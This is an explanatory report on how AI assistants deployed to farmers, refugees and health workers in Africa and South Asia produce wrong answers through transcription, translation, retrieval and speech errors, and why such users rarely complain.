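# Overseeing AI assistants whose users have little power to complain

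## Who uses these assistants, and who stands between them and the model?

An AI assistant answers people's questions, by text or voice, using a language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a vast body of text and writes by predicting one word fragment after another. Since about 2023, aid agencies, charities and governments have offered such assistants to farmers, refugees, patients, teachers and village health workers, many of them in Africa and South Asia. Many of these users read little, own only a basic phone, or speak a language that the models handle poorly. They rarely choose the tool and almost never pay for it. The organisation that offers the assistant (the deployer) usually relies on a model built by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic (the developer).

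All of these assistants give some wrong answers, which somebody has to find and get corrected. In ordinary commerce, dissatisfied customers do much of this by complaining or taking their money elsewhere. The users described here are badly placed to do either.

### By phone, by message, through a health worker

Assistants that people can reach by phone call require the least equipment. India's government launched Bharat-VISTAAR, a farm-advice service, on 17 February 2026. Farmers without a smartphone can dial 155261 and ask aloud about crops or government schemes, according to Tech Observer's *Centre Launches AI-Powered Bharat-VISTAAR Platform for Farmers*. By July the service had handled more than 7.2 million questions from more than 300,000 farmers, according to the Press Information Bureau's *The New Era of Indian Agriculture and Allied Sectors* (2026). Those totals combine the phone line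 with a website, an app and a chatbot, according to IndiAgri's *AI reaches over 5.28 crore farmers, but Centre yet to assess impact* (2026), so the number of farmers who phoned is unknown. The 140 million in the title of *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture*, by the government think tank NITI Aayog, is the number of farmers the government hopes to reach. The service began in Hindi and English, and in November the state of Telangana moved to offer it in Telugu, according to the Telugu-language newspaper Andhrajyothy (2026).

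Where people own smartphones, a deployer can put the assistant inside a messaging app they already use. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), a large aid agency, runs an AI mentor for teachers called aprendIA on WhatsApp. In *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*, the agency's research chief, Jeannie Annan (2026), wrote that aprendIA was on track to reach nearly a million children in Nigeria by the end of 2026, at an estimated $0.20 per child. The assistant's users are these children's teachers, a much smaller group.

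Other people depend on an assistant they never use themselves. A frontline worker (a health worker, farm adviser or aid worker who meets people in person) asks the question and passes on the answer. The health nonprofit PATH has set up a trial of a voice hotline for rural health workers in Nigeria (*New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline*). The closest figure to a national user count for this kind of indirect use comes from India, where more than 10,000 government farm advisers use an AI pest-surveillance tool that covers 73 crops. The tool detects infestations, a narrower job than answering open questions, but each adviser serves many farmers, so the people who act on its output must far outnumber those who use it.

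User counts in this field deserve some suspicion. Signpost, the IRC's information service for displaced people, has reached 20 million people by Annan's count, and nearly 591,000 of them had one-to-one guidance from human moderators. For the AI part of the service, data.org's project profile *International Rescue Committee (IRC)* gives 9,202 people served. *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact* (Mandefro, 2026), a review of eleven projects for the nonprofit technology network NetHope, gives 1.9 million, about 200 times as many. The larger figure may include visitors to the wider service and the smaller one only people in a pilot, but neither source explains its count. The discrepancy matters because nobody can work out how often users report wrong answers without knowing how many answers the assistant gave, and to whom.

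### Why organisations deploy them anyway

The main argument for these assistants is that human advisers are scarce. *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (Pethe, 2026) reports that India has about 200,000 public farm advisers, or one for every 1,150 farmers, and that they reach only a tenth of farm households. It puts Kenya's ratio at about one for every 5,000 farmers, against a recommended one for every 400. It also reports that Indian officials are 22 times more likely to reach a large farmer than one with less than a hectare. Women and farmers in remote places also get less advice. Dealers in seed and pesticide fill some of the gap, but their income depends on what they recommend.

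In places hit by war or disaster, help is often disappearing. Annan says aid has shrunk by 25% since 2024, while almost 260 million people need assistance, and describes clinics closing and vaccines going undelivered. Without an assistant, even a flawed one, someone whose nearest nurse has gone may get no advice at all. Such an assistant may also save staff time. When the IRC tested Signpost's assistant for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya, staff reported working about 70% faster. The share of its answers that passed staff checks rose from 52% to 77%. Because nearly one in four still failed, the IRC kept a human between the assistant and the client and kept the most sensitive questions away from the model.

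This is a good argument for trying, but much weaker evidence that users end up better off. In July 2026 India's junior agriculture minister told parliament that the government had made no comprehensive assessment of what AI had done for farming. A farmer may also lack something other than advice. Pethe imagines a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize, learns correctly that fall armyworm is eating it, and cannot afford the spray that the app recommends. A wrong answer can be worse than none, because a farmer who buys the wrong chemical loses the money as well as the crop.

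### From the developer to the user

Ask Viamo Anything uses several software systems to answer a simple phone call. Viamo, a social enterprise, first piloted this voice assistant in Zambia in May 2023, and it works on any mobile phone without an internet connection. According to the news site Techsoma, speech recognition software transcribes the caller's words, the language model works on the transcript alongside curated material for the caller's country, and a synthetic voice reads out the reply.

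Many assistants use retrieval, in which the system searches a fixed collection of vetted documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model to answer from. Some also use machine translation to turn questions in poorly supported languages into English for the model, then translate its answers back. Each of these steps can introduce errors.

The quality of the software also limits whom a deployer can serve. When Viamo planned its 2024 expansion, it gave priority to the languages its speech recognition model supported best: Urdu in Pakistan, Hindi in India, Swahili in Tanzania and English in Nigeria. This did not help Nigerians who speak only Hausa or Tiv. The lack of support for such languages is hard to fix because developers train models mostly on text from the web. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that countries with very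 many languages, such as Papua New Guinea, Nigeria and Chad, are among the least active online. In such regions, an entry-level smartphone can cost the poorest fifth of people up to 48% of a month's income, which is a good reason to offer a voice line and partly explains why so little of their language ends up on the web.

Several organisations share the work of running an assistant. Viamo is a vendor, a firm that supplies the software connecting the developer's general-purpose model (the base model), the document collection and the phone line. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reports in *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (2025) that Viamo works with operators in 25 countries. The GSMA funded Viamo's disaster-advice line in Urdu, and the operator Ufone carries the calls, according to GSMA's *Viamo Pakistan*. In Mozambique, the health nonprofit Jhpiego is building a hotline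 with Viamo for people who care for orphans and vulnerable children living with HIV. The IRC names Google.org, Zendesk and Cisco among those who helped it design the Signpost system. Anthropic and OpenAI are also partners, and local charities can build their own assistants on the platform.

The table sets out what each of them can normally see of a conversation. Contracts and technical choices can widen or narrow the view.

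| Link in the chain | Example | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, Anthropic | The text that reaches the model: the question after any transcription or translation, the deployer's instructions and the retrieved passages. Nothing, if the deployer runs a downloaded model on its own machines |
| Vendor | Viamo | Potentially everything from the recording to the spoken reply |
| Phone network or messaging platform | Ufone, WhatsApp | Who made contact, when and for how long; access to the content depends on the set-up |
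| Funder | GSMA, Google.org | Totals and progress reports, rarely a conversation |
| Deployer | IRC, Jhpiego | Stored conversations, if its contract gives access and somebody reads them |
| Local partner | A charity working with Signpost | Whatever the deployer shares, plus what people mention in person |
| Frontline worker | A rural health worker in Nigeria | The answer, and the person it concerns |
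| User | A farmer or patient | The final answer and, later, what came of it |

The vendor and the deployer can look through thousands of conversations, but only the user can see the field or the sick child being asked about. The user usually knows of only one conversation, and in a voice call cannot even check whether the software heard the question correctly. When a frontline worker asks on a patient's behalf, the patient may not know that a machine contributed to the advice. So the people with evidence that an answer was wrong are usually not the people with evidence that many others got the same answer. A complaint is one way to combine the two kinds of evidence.

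### What it takes to complain

If an assistant tells a farmer to mix a pesticide at half the proper strength, four things have to happen before her experience can improve the answer for the next caller.

A caller who gets bad advice about spraying for insects has to notice the error before she can complain. If the spray fails, the cause could also be rain, late application, resistant insects or a counterfeit product, and by then weeks have passed since the call. If she turned to the assistant because no expert was available, she also has little to check its answer against.

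If she does suspect the assistant, she needs a usable complaint channel, meaning a hotline, desk, box or message line that takes reports of problems. She has to know it exists and be able to afford it. It also has to work in her language and on her phone, so a feedback button in an app doesn't help if she reached the assistant by calling.

The channel also has to be safe to use. Bharat-VISTAAR answers questions about 18 central government schemes, including some that pay farmers, and it belongs to the same government that runs those schemes. A farmer might well wonder whether criticising the assistant could affect what they receive from those schemes. Refugees who receive food, cash or legal help from the organisation behind the assistant have more to lose. This fear can keep people silent even where no official would retaliate.

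Last, someone has to act on the complaint. The person who receives it may have no access to the documents or the model, and may not know who does. Mandefro found that the aid sector has no shared way of deciding whether the developer, the organisation running the project or the funder is accountable when AI-informed decisions cause harm. Which of them could change an answer in practice is a separate question, and depends on where the error arose.

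An error is corrected only if every one of these steps succeeds, so the chances multiply. If each step had an even chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, one wrong answer in eight would produce a complaint and one in sixteen would lead to a change. Those odds are invented, and they are probably too high for most of the people described here. Adding a hotline may achieve little by itself, because in this example even a channel that turned every complaint into a change would only raise the share of errors corrected from one in sixteen to one in eight.

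### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of how organisations learn that they are doing badly. Customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit reduces a firm's revenue without anyone having to explain what went wrong. Voice gives the firm more information but takes more effort, and it usually has more force when the complainer could credibly leave.

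Hirschman's starting point was the Nigerian state railway, which kept losing freight to lorries and did not improve. The treasury covered its losses, so customers leaving did it little harm, and those who left were the ones most likely to have complained. Free assistants share the first of these problems, because users who pay nothing take no money away when they leave. Viamo earns its revenue from organisations that want to reach its callers, such as UNICEF, and a deployer like the IRC answers to its donors. A caller who stops using the service affects its income only if one of these funders finds out and cares.

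Users have even less power to complain when there is no rival supplier. If a farmer stops using the only advice line in her language, she goes back to the pesticide dealer or gets no advice at all. A threat to leave would hardly be credible, so her complaint carries less weight. Annan, who favours using AI in aid work, concedes that people in crisis are the least able to refuse a technology, dispute its mistakes or stop using it.

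Vendors can see when callers stop phoning, and a funder could ask what share of callers phone again after a first call. But the published figures are mostly running totals, which cannot fall. A farmer who phones Bharat-VISTAAR once, gets a useless answer and never tries again still adds one farmer and one question to the government's count.

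## Where do wrong answers come from?

*Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) uses an imagined phone call to explain how five real assistants work. A bean farmer in Embu County, Kenya, where the rain is late this year, phones an advice line and asks in Swahili when to plant. Five to eight seconds later, a synthetic voice answers in Swahili. Teams of charities and companies built the five assistants in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar under AIEP, a project the Gates Foundation funded.

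The farmer's call passes through speech recognition, a language model and a synthetic voice, as a call to Viamo does. The system translates her question into English for the model, then translates the answer back into Swahili. Because planting depends on rain, the system also fetches a weather forecast, which the model combines with planting advice from its document collection. If the advice is wrong, the farmer cannot tell which step failed.

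### One call, step by step

Errors can first arise when software transcribes her question. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) tested up to ten speech recognition models on 10,934 field recordings. The lowest word error rates (roughly, how many words the software gets wrong, drops or adds for every hundred spoken) were 16.2% in Hindi and 35.1% in Odia.

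Many of those errors are harmless, but some change the question. In *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain*, Singh, Pedapudi and colleagues (2026) counted the worst ones in recordings from FarmerChat, an assistant run by the nonprofit Digital Green. The software turned the Hindi word for medicine or pesticide into "claim" 335 times, fertilizer into "food" 194 times and leaf into "address" 144 times. Tractors and televisions drown out some callers, and about one recording in five has more than one speaker, often because a relative or farm adviser is helping with the phone. Using a language model as judge, Singh and colleagues found that one system's transcripts lost the farmer's point entirely in 6% of the quietest recordings and 10% of the noisiest. FarmerChat then treats the transcript as if the farmer had typed it, without checking whether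 it makes sense.

Translation can make a small mishearing much worse. The AIEP teams found that some Hindi speakers pronounce "mushroom" roughly as "mushraum", which the software transcribed as a similar-sounding Hindi word, *machchharon*. The translation model correctly translated that word as "mosquitoes", and the system searched for advice on mosquitoes. Spelling also caused errors. Hindi writers spell the word for paddy, the rice crop, in more than one way, and two of the best translation models available translated some of the spellings as "money".

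In less widely supported languages, two steps that work separately, such as transcription and translation, may not work together. Digital Green and two partners recorded more than 500 farmers speaking Gikuyu, a language spoken by millions of Kenyans, for a total of 275 hours. They used the 76 validated hours to train what was then the best Gikuyu speech recognition model. When they fed its transcripts to translation software, the quality dropped sharply. Collis and colleagues suspect that the cause is the accent marks on some Gikuyu vowels, which transcription models write in different ways. Native speakers can still work out the word, but the translation software produces substantially different English.

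Even with a perfect English question, the system can search for the wrong thing. *KrishokTech* (2026), which describes a Bengali farm assistant, gives the example of a farmer who asks which pesticide to spray but doesn't name the crop. The search may then return guidance for a different crop, and the model will write a fluent answer from it. In Embu, the same mistake could give a woman who grows beans a planting date for maize.

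The assistant then has to translate its answer back into the farmer's language, and a model that translates well into one language may fail in a neighbouring one. *Kissan-Dost* (Ali, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared translation models for a farm assistant in Pakistan, scoring their quality automatically from 0 to 1. Meta's Llama 3.3 scored 0.81 in Urdu but zero in Punjabi, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.83 and 0.75. A deployer that tested only in Urdu would have had little reason to prefer one model over the other.

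Finally, the synthetic voice can misread a correct text. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex-Text Robustness Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis for Low-Resource Multilingual Text-to-Speech*, tested three speech synthesisers in Swahili, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian. They found weaknesses that do not show up in ordinary short sentences. Some synthesisers had trouble with numbers, others with names or long sentences. A voice can also sound natural while leaving words out, which is a serious problem for advice full of doses and dates. Such mistakes are hard to trace because the stored text is correct and only the farmer heard the error.

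### Do the errors add up?

Suppose the system has five steps: transcribing, translating into English, answering, translating back and speaking. Suppose also that each step preserves the meaning 95% of the time, and that a failure at one step makes a failure at another no more or less likely. The share of questions that get through all five intact is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

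If a system has five steps and each fails one time in twenty, it gives a wrong answer nearly one time in four. If each step worked 99% of the time, 95% of answers would be right, compared with 59% if each step worked 90% of the time.

Assuming that steps fail independently probably underestimates average accuracy. A strong regional accent or an unusual crop name can cause several steps to fail on the same question, which still produces only one wrong answer. If the same 5% of questions failed at every step, 95% of answers would still be correct. But the wrong answers would then go repeatedly to speakers of the least supported dialects and growers of the least common crops, and an average accuracy figure would not show this.

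*VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) measured the losses on 2,001 spoken quiz questions in Telugu, a major language of southern India. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered several versions of the questions, and Gemini also graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| What the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Correct Telugu text | 3.63 |
| English text translated by people | 3.52 |
| The Telugu recording itself | 3.28 |
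| Telugu text transcribed by software | 3.09 to 3.40 |
| English text transcribed and translated by software | 2.44 to 2.80 |

Switching to English did little harm when people did the translating. Most of the damage came from the translation software. In one case, the transcription software mistranscribed a question about what causes ringworm, and the model answered "heat" instead of fungus. Even good translations sometimes removed context. When a question in Telugu asked about "our country's first satellite", meaning India's, the model correctly named Aryabhata. When the same question was asked in English, it named the Soviet satellite Sputnik.

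A later step can also correct an earlier step's error, which the multiplication doesn't account for. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for village health workers in the Indian state of Rajasthan. One worker asked by voice about a newborn who was breathing slowly. The Hindi words for breath (*saans*) and mother-in-law (*saas*) differ by a nasal sound, and the transcript referred to a baby's "slow mother-in-law". The model replied that there was probably a translation error and answered the question about slow breathing.

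The model could make that repair because it received the Hindi text as well as the English translation, and because the misheard question was absurd. But "How do I get rid of mosquitoes?" is a sensible question, and a model that receives only the English can't tell from it that the farmer grows mushrooms. About a quarter of the words in Digital Green's list of farming terms sound exactly like another word on the list, so some mishearings will produce a sensible question about the wrong thing.

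Newer systems avoid some of these errors by removing steps. A model that takes Swahili text and answers in Swahili needs neither translation step, which raises the share of intact answers in the invented example from 77% to 86%. Some models accept speech directly. *NaijaS2ST* (2026) compared ways of translating speech between English and Nigerian languages, and found that Google's Gemini 3.1, working from the audio, beat a chain of separate transcription and translation models. But a system that goes straight from audio to answer may leave no transcript. Anyone investigating a bad answer would then have to listen to the recording, if the deployer kept it, to find out whether the model had misheard.

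### Errors that perfect translation would leave in place

A farmer can get bad advice even if she speaks fluent English and the system transcribes every word correctly, because the assistant's documents may not cover her situation. The AIEP teams assembled collections from dozens of sources, in some cases more than 100. Most of the good material was in English, and some of it left out important local crops or practical advice for the region. Staff had to find documents, negotiate access to some of them, check them and keep them up to date. If the collection has nothing useful about a farmer's crop, the model may answer from its training data or from a passage about something similar.

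Advice can also be right in one place and wrong in another. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (Singh, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Digital Green's experts reviewed more than 25,000 questions and answers from India, Kenya, Ethiopia and Nigeria. Basic principles, such as the balance of nutrients a crop needs, carried over between countries, but pests, planting calendars and permitted pesticides did not. Rice farmers in Bihar and western Kenya face different insects and rules, so a Kenyan farmer who follows a recommendation copied accurately from an Indian manual could end up looking for a product she cannot legally buy, or using a dose meant for a different formulation.

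Other details are known only to the farmer. Agronomists working with AIEP found it difficult to write test questions with one correct answer. The right amount of fertilizer, for example, depends on what grew in the field before, what the farmer has already applied, what the local shop stocks and what she can pay for. In a survey of farmers who used the AIEP assistants, half of those who had not followed the advice said they lacked the money or could not get the supplies. A human adviser standing in the field could see some of this and ask about the rest. An assistant could ask too, but the pause of several seconds before every reply on a phone call discourages long conversations.

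It is debatable whether advice the farmer can't afford to follow counts as a wrong answer. An agronomist grading the text would probably pass it, but it still fails the farmer, and a deployer that measures only factual accuracy will miss that failure.

### How much worse are answers in other languages?

The largest test with users of the kind described here took place in Nepal. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries*, Sharma, Khadka and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,035 people through schools, mothers' groups and community meetings. About a fifth were volunteer health workers. Between October 2023 and February 2024, they questioned two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, one of which could look up passages in 22 Nepali health documents. Four specialists then graded the answers to about 14,000 questions.

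The specialists judged 62.1% of answers accurate and 13.8% inaccurate, with most of the rest partly right. But only 35.1% were "proper", the study's term for answers that are accurate, complete, in the right language and free of other faults. The most common fault by far was incompleteness, which affected 74% of answers. About one question in ten was asked in Nepali but answered in English. The specialists marked 98 answers as unsafe, less than 1% of the total, though a single bad answer on a subject like violence or abortion can do great harm.

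These numbers need careful reading, because the model was already old when the study appeared and the team's own setup partly caused one of the worst results. The team had set a length limit to keep replies short, and it cut off 65% of them mid-sentence. The cutoffs had nothing to do with Nepali or the model's medical knowledge, and a deployer could make the same mistake today with the best model available.

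When the researchers put 100 of the questions to the newer GPT-4, 50% of its answers were accurate, compared with 26% for GPT-3.5. The questions in that sample must have been unusually hard, or the grading unusually strict, since GPT-3.5's answers were 62.1% accurate overall, but the comparison between the two models is still informative. Of GPT-4's 21 inaccurate answers, 17 were in Nepali written in Latin letters, which is how most of the users typed. It did better when it answered the same kind of question in Nepali script.

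Since then, the best models have closed much of the gap between languages. *HealMed* (2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 medical questions in each of nine languages, using translations corrected by doctors and other medical experts. On the questions with fixed answers, five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, were only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the six better-supported languages. They answered 79% to 84% correctly in those three languages, while none of the open or specialised medical models got above 60%. One of these, Qwen2.5-72B, was 26.8 points less accurate in those three languages than in the other six.

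The average across the three languages makes the models look a little better than they would be for an assistant in East or southern Africa. On average, the 14 models did about as well in Thai as in Japanese or Chinese, but they scored 15.4 points lower in Swahili than in English, and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. Several of the open models tested date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better. For now, a deployer that chooses a small downloadable model, to save money or to keep conversations on its own machines, should not assume that results for the leading commercial models apply to the smaller one.

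Evidence from Rwanda also favours the stronger models. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (*Nature Health*, 2026) reports that Gemini 2 and GPT-4o scored about 4.5 out of 5 on health questions, higher than local clinicians. The models did only slightly worse in Kinyarwanda and still outscored the clinicians. This is the best available evidence that a low-resource language (one with little digital text or speech for training models) need not mean poor answers. However, the study compares written answers, and a caller also depends on transcription and speech synthesis.

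Open-ended advice may show differences between languages that fixed-answer tests miss. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) generated ten answers to each question in each language and had a language model grade them. Every model tested gave consistently worse answers in Hindi and Swahili than in English. To check whether the grader was biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, so the weakness was in the content.

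The gap has narrowed most for written questions put to the strongest commercial models in languages with a moderate amount of text online. Collis and colleagues saw clear gains from OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in some African languages, but results remained poor in the least supported ones. Speech recorded in a noisy field is still harder to handle. Singh and Pedapudi's team at Digital Green made useful progress by cutting word errors by 16% to 23% on three commercial speech models, mainly by separating the farmer's voice from other voices, but most of the errors remain.

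### Safety filters have language problems too

Many deployers add a filter, a second program that checks each answer against a written policy before the user sees it. The filter is often a language model itself, so it may have the same weaknesses as the model it checks. Pakzad and Nissani (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, using 30 questions of the kind that arise in asylum cases, each in English and Farsi. Three models answered the questions, and three filters scored the answers against equivalent English and Farsi versions of a policy the researchers had written.

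Changing the language of the policy, which should have made no difference, shifted the score that a filter called Glider gave the same answer by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on which model had written the answer. A pass-or-fail filter that used GPT-5 nano changed its result in 10% to 21% of cases. A third filter, FlowJudge, almost never changed its score, but mostly because it gave nearly every answer a high score. It rated English answers about 0.4 points higher than Pakzad did, and Farsi answers up to 1.2 points higher. Glider also flagged names and terms that did not appear in the answers.

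This was a small test with one human grader, and Glider and FlowJudge each ran only once, so some of the variation may be chance. But the effect on Glider seems too large for chance alone to explain. A deployer that tested its filter only in English would not know how well it protected Farsi speakers.

Some dangerous answers would pass any general-purpose filter. Advice to contact your embassy is sensible for a tourist who has lost a passport, but a political refugee from Iran who followed it could alert the government that he or she had fled. Linguists from Respond Crisis Translation, a translators' network, found this advice in a Farsi answer while working with Pakzad's organisation, Taraaz, on a wider comparison. The network's *Lost in AI mistranslation* covers 655 evaluations of answers in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small. In one scenario,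 an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss could not see a doctor. When asked in English, Gemini sometimes declined to list herbal remedies and urged medical care, but the answers in the other languages always listed them.

Those models are no longer the best available, and nobody has published the same comparison with current ones. One proposed improvement is to let filters search the web, since a filter that reads only the text cannot tell whether a legal deadline or a charity's phone number is right. In June 2026 Pakzad's team had 35 people at a conference compare filters with and without web search. According to *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026), the two reached the same verdict 90% of the time. The filter with search caught a factual error that the other had passed. How often a filter searched depended heavily on the model behind it. Claude Sonnet 4.6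 searched on every run, while GPT-5 nano hardly ever did.

### Which errors could the user notice?

Users can recognize some failures without any expertise. A farmer who asks about mushrooms and hears about mosquitoes knows immediately that something is wrong, as does a Nepali speaker who gets a reply in English or a reply that cuts off mid-sentence. They can ask again, and if there is a complaint channel, they have something definite to report.

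Suppose a pesticide label gives the dose as 2 millilitres per litre of water and the assistant gives it as 20. The answer is about the right crop and insect, is in good Swahili, and sounds just like a correct one. Neither the farmer nor the refugee whom an assistant sends to the embassy has anything to check the answer against. A missing warning may be even harder to notice, because the answer contains nothing false.

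Mishearing and mistranslation more often produce obviously absurd answers, because they tend to change the subject. Faults in the documents, the search or the model's own knowledge more often lead to answers that are on topic but get a detail wrong. The division is rough, since a synthetic voice can misread a number and a misheard word can turn one crop into another. Better speech recognition and translation may make absurd answers rarer, so that users cannot detect a larger share of the remaining errors.

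Careful design can make some hidden errors visible. The Bengali assistant *KrishokTech* can ask the farmer for missing information or for confirmation before it answers, and it deletes doses that its documents do not support. Digital Green has designed a similar check that could ask a caller to confirm a doubtful crop or chemical name, but it has not yet measured how well the check works. A farmer can easily confirm that she grows beans, but not that 20 millilitres is the right dose.

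This limits what complaints could achieve even if users reported everything they noticed. A deployer would hear mostly about mosquitoes and unfinished sentences. It could fix those problems and see complaints fall while still giving out the wrong dose.

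## Why do users so seldom report a wrong answer?

Even when a user notices a wrong answer, the deployer learns nothing from her unless she tells someone. The reporting rate is the share of wrong answers that lead to a recorded complaint. Deployers seldom publish it, so most of the evidence on why people stay silent comes from related fields, such as tests of phones and interviews with borrowers.

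### What people tell an interviewer

A deployer that gets few complaints could interview users, but people often tell an interviewer what she seems to want to hear, a tendency called response bias. In *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) measured how strong this bias can be among 450 men in Bangalore, India.

An interviewer showed each man a 21-second clip from a local music video on two identical smartphones, one after the other. She said that she was trying to improve video players and that one of the phones ran her new player. She then asked him for his honest opinion on which clip looked better, or whether they looked the same.

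The clips were identical for 200 of the men. Half of these men were students at an elite science institute, and half drove auto-rickshaws for $5 to $10 a day. Some met a woman who had grown up in the neighbourhood, and others met a white foreign woman who needed a translator to talk to the drivers.

| Interviewer and participants | Preferred the interviewer's player | Preferred the other | Saw no difference |
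|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign interviewer, drivers | 35 | 7 | 8 |
| Local interviewer, drivers | 19 | 9 | 22 |
| Foreign interviewer, students | 25 | 11 | 14 |
| Local interviewer, students | 24 | 14 | 12 |
| All | 103 | 41 | 56 |

Only 56 of the 200 correctly said that the clips looked the same. Those who stated a preference favored the interviewer's player by 2.5 to one. When the foreign woman asked the drivers, they favored it by five to one.

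For the other 250 men, the researchers made one clip visibly worse, cutting its resolution from 640 by 480 pixels to 120 by 90 and halving the number of frames per second. When the interviewer claimed neither player as her own, only four of 50 drivers preferred the bad clip. When the foreign interviewer said the bad clip was running on her player, 27 of 50 preferred it and 19 preferred the good one. With the local interviewer, 18 preferred the bad clip and 29 the good one. Students were harder to sway, but the number who chose the bad clip rose from one to ten in 50.

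A lead of 27 to 19 could easily be chance, so the experiment does not prove that drivers as a group favoured the worse clip. But the rise from four to 27 is far too large for chance to explain. The evidence that a foreign interviewer makes the bias worse is weaker, because that difference was barely statistically significant with the degraded clip and not significant with the identical ones.

Asking people for their reasons would not have exposed the problem. One student watched two identical clips and said the interviewer's player had the better frame rate. Dell and colleagues concluded that many participants sincerely believed what they told the interviewer. Another man asked her not to be cross if his honest opinion wasn't the right one.

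The results come from men only, and both interviewers were women, so they do not show how a female health worker or a mother with a sick child would answer. Each interview lasted two or three minutes, and the men had nothing to lose by praising a video clip. A farmer who has used an assistant for a season and lost money on its advice might speak more frankly. But a refugee who depends on the deployer for food or cash might speak less frankly than the drivers, who did not depend on the interviewer for anything.

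The foreign interviewer also always had her translator with her, so the effect of her status can't be separated from the effect of having two people question the driver. And people do not flatter outsiders everywhere. Dell and colleagues cite research in Kenya in which people admitted lying to interviewers they did not know because they distrusted the interviewers' motives. The five-to-one ratio comes from one street in Bangalore and may not hold elsewhere. But in other settings too, praise collected by the people who supply a tool is weak evidence that the tool works.

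### Trust, gratitude and self-blame

Some users may see nothing to complain about. Kapania and colleagues found in 2022 that people in India often treat AI judgements as correct and safe whatever the stakes, according to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. Kapania's team interviewed 32 people and surveyed 459, of whom 79% were willing to accept AI decisions. The researchers called this AI authority, meaning that the system had power over what people did without adequate evidence of what it could do. They associated it with faith, forgiveness, self-blame and gratitude.

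All four make complaints less likely. The survey came before ChatGPT, though, and attitudes may have changed as people saw chatbots make mistakes. Response bias may also have inflated the 79%, since people may tell a researcher they accept AI just to be agreeable.

Retrieval may strengthen users' trust in a chatbot's answers. In interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, people in India and the United States often assumed that a chatbot had read and understood the sources it linked to, and that its answer therefore reflected them accurately. A deployer has good reason to tell farmers that its advice comes from the agriculture ministry's manuals, but farmers will then trust an answer just as much when the search returned a passage about the wrong crop.

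Gratitude can keep people quiet even when they know they have been harmed. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (Ramesh, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 29 instant-loan app borrowers, mainly in two southern Indian states. These apps use machine learning to decide who gets small loans, often within minutes. Most of the borrowers had low or lower-middle incomes, and all had lost income in the pandemic. Banks had asked them for documents they did not have, and relatives had humiliated them when they asked for help.

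The apps often took 20% to 25% of the loan in fees before paying it out, and several requested access to borrowers' contacts and photos. Some lenders harassed late payers and their friends and families. One man lost friends and his job after a lender sent his photo and details to people he knew. He told nobody how upset he was and at one point attempted suicide.

Very few of the borrowers criticised the apps. One said they could not find fault with something that had helped when everyone else had abandoned them. When an app rejected one woman's application without explanation, she assumed she had made a typing mistake. Others felt ashamed, which made them less likely to tell friends or look for help. Several were delighted to take part in the study because it gave them a chance to thank the loan companies.

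A farmer whose only other source of advice is a pesticide dealer might feel something similar about a free phone line. If its answer makes no sense, she may think she spoke unclearly, and if the spray fails, she may think she mixed it wrongly. The comparison is limited because borrowers owed the lenders money, which some considered a religious duty to repay, while a caller owes an advice line nothing. We also can't tell from the interviews what share of borrowers felt this way. Ramesh and colleagues note that the lead interviewer's name and dialect revealed a privileged caste and class, which may have influenced what people said. Some of the gratitude may also have been response bias.

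### Happy farmers who did not understand the advice

The farm assistants built under AIEP in Kenya and Bihar did very well in a satisfaction survey. Collis and colleagues report that the research firm 60 Decibels asked more than 800 farmers, 38% of them women, how likely they were to recommend the service, on a scale from 0 to 10. The net promoter score, a standard measure of customer satisfaction, is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less, so it can range from −100 to 100.

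The assistants averaged about 60, compared with the firm's benchmarks for digital farm services of 46 worldwide, 40 in Bihar and 26 in Kenya. Women gave higher scores than men. Yet 33% of the farmers said the information was not easy to understand, and farmers with less education were more likely to say so.

Some farmers must have been both confused and satisfied. The score is the percentage of farmers who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or less, so a score of 60 means that at most 20% answered 6 or less (80 − 20 = 60). Since 33% had trouble understanding, at least about 13% had trouble and still gave the service 7 or more out of 10.

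These farmers may have meant what they said. Someone who has never had an adviser may reasonably recommend a service that she only half understands. Politeness should also have inflated the benchmark scores, so the comparison suggests that farmers liked these assistants better than most digital services. But they were asked whether they would recommend the assistant, and their answers provide little evidence about whether its doses were right.

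The sample also makes the results look better than they would be for farmers in general. About 30% of those surveyed had a university, polytechnic or other higher qualification, a far larger share than among ordinary smallholders. Since less educated farmers had more trouble with the information, the share of all smallholders who would struggle is probably above a third. Those who would not recommend an assistant mostly complained that its information was incomplete or irrelevant, faults a farmer can recognise.

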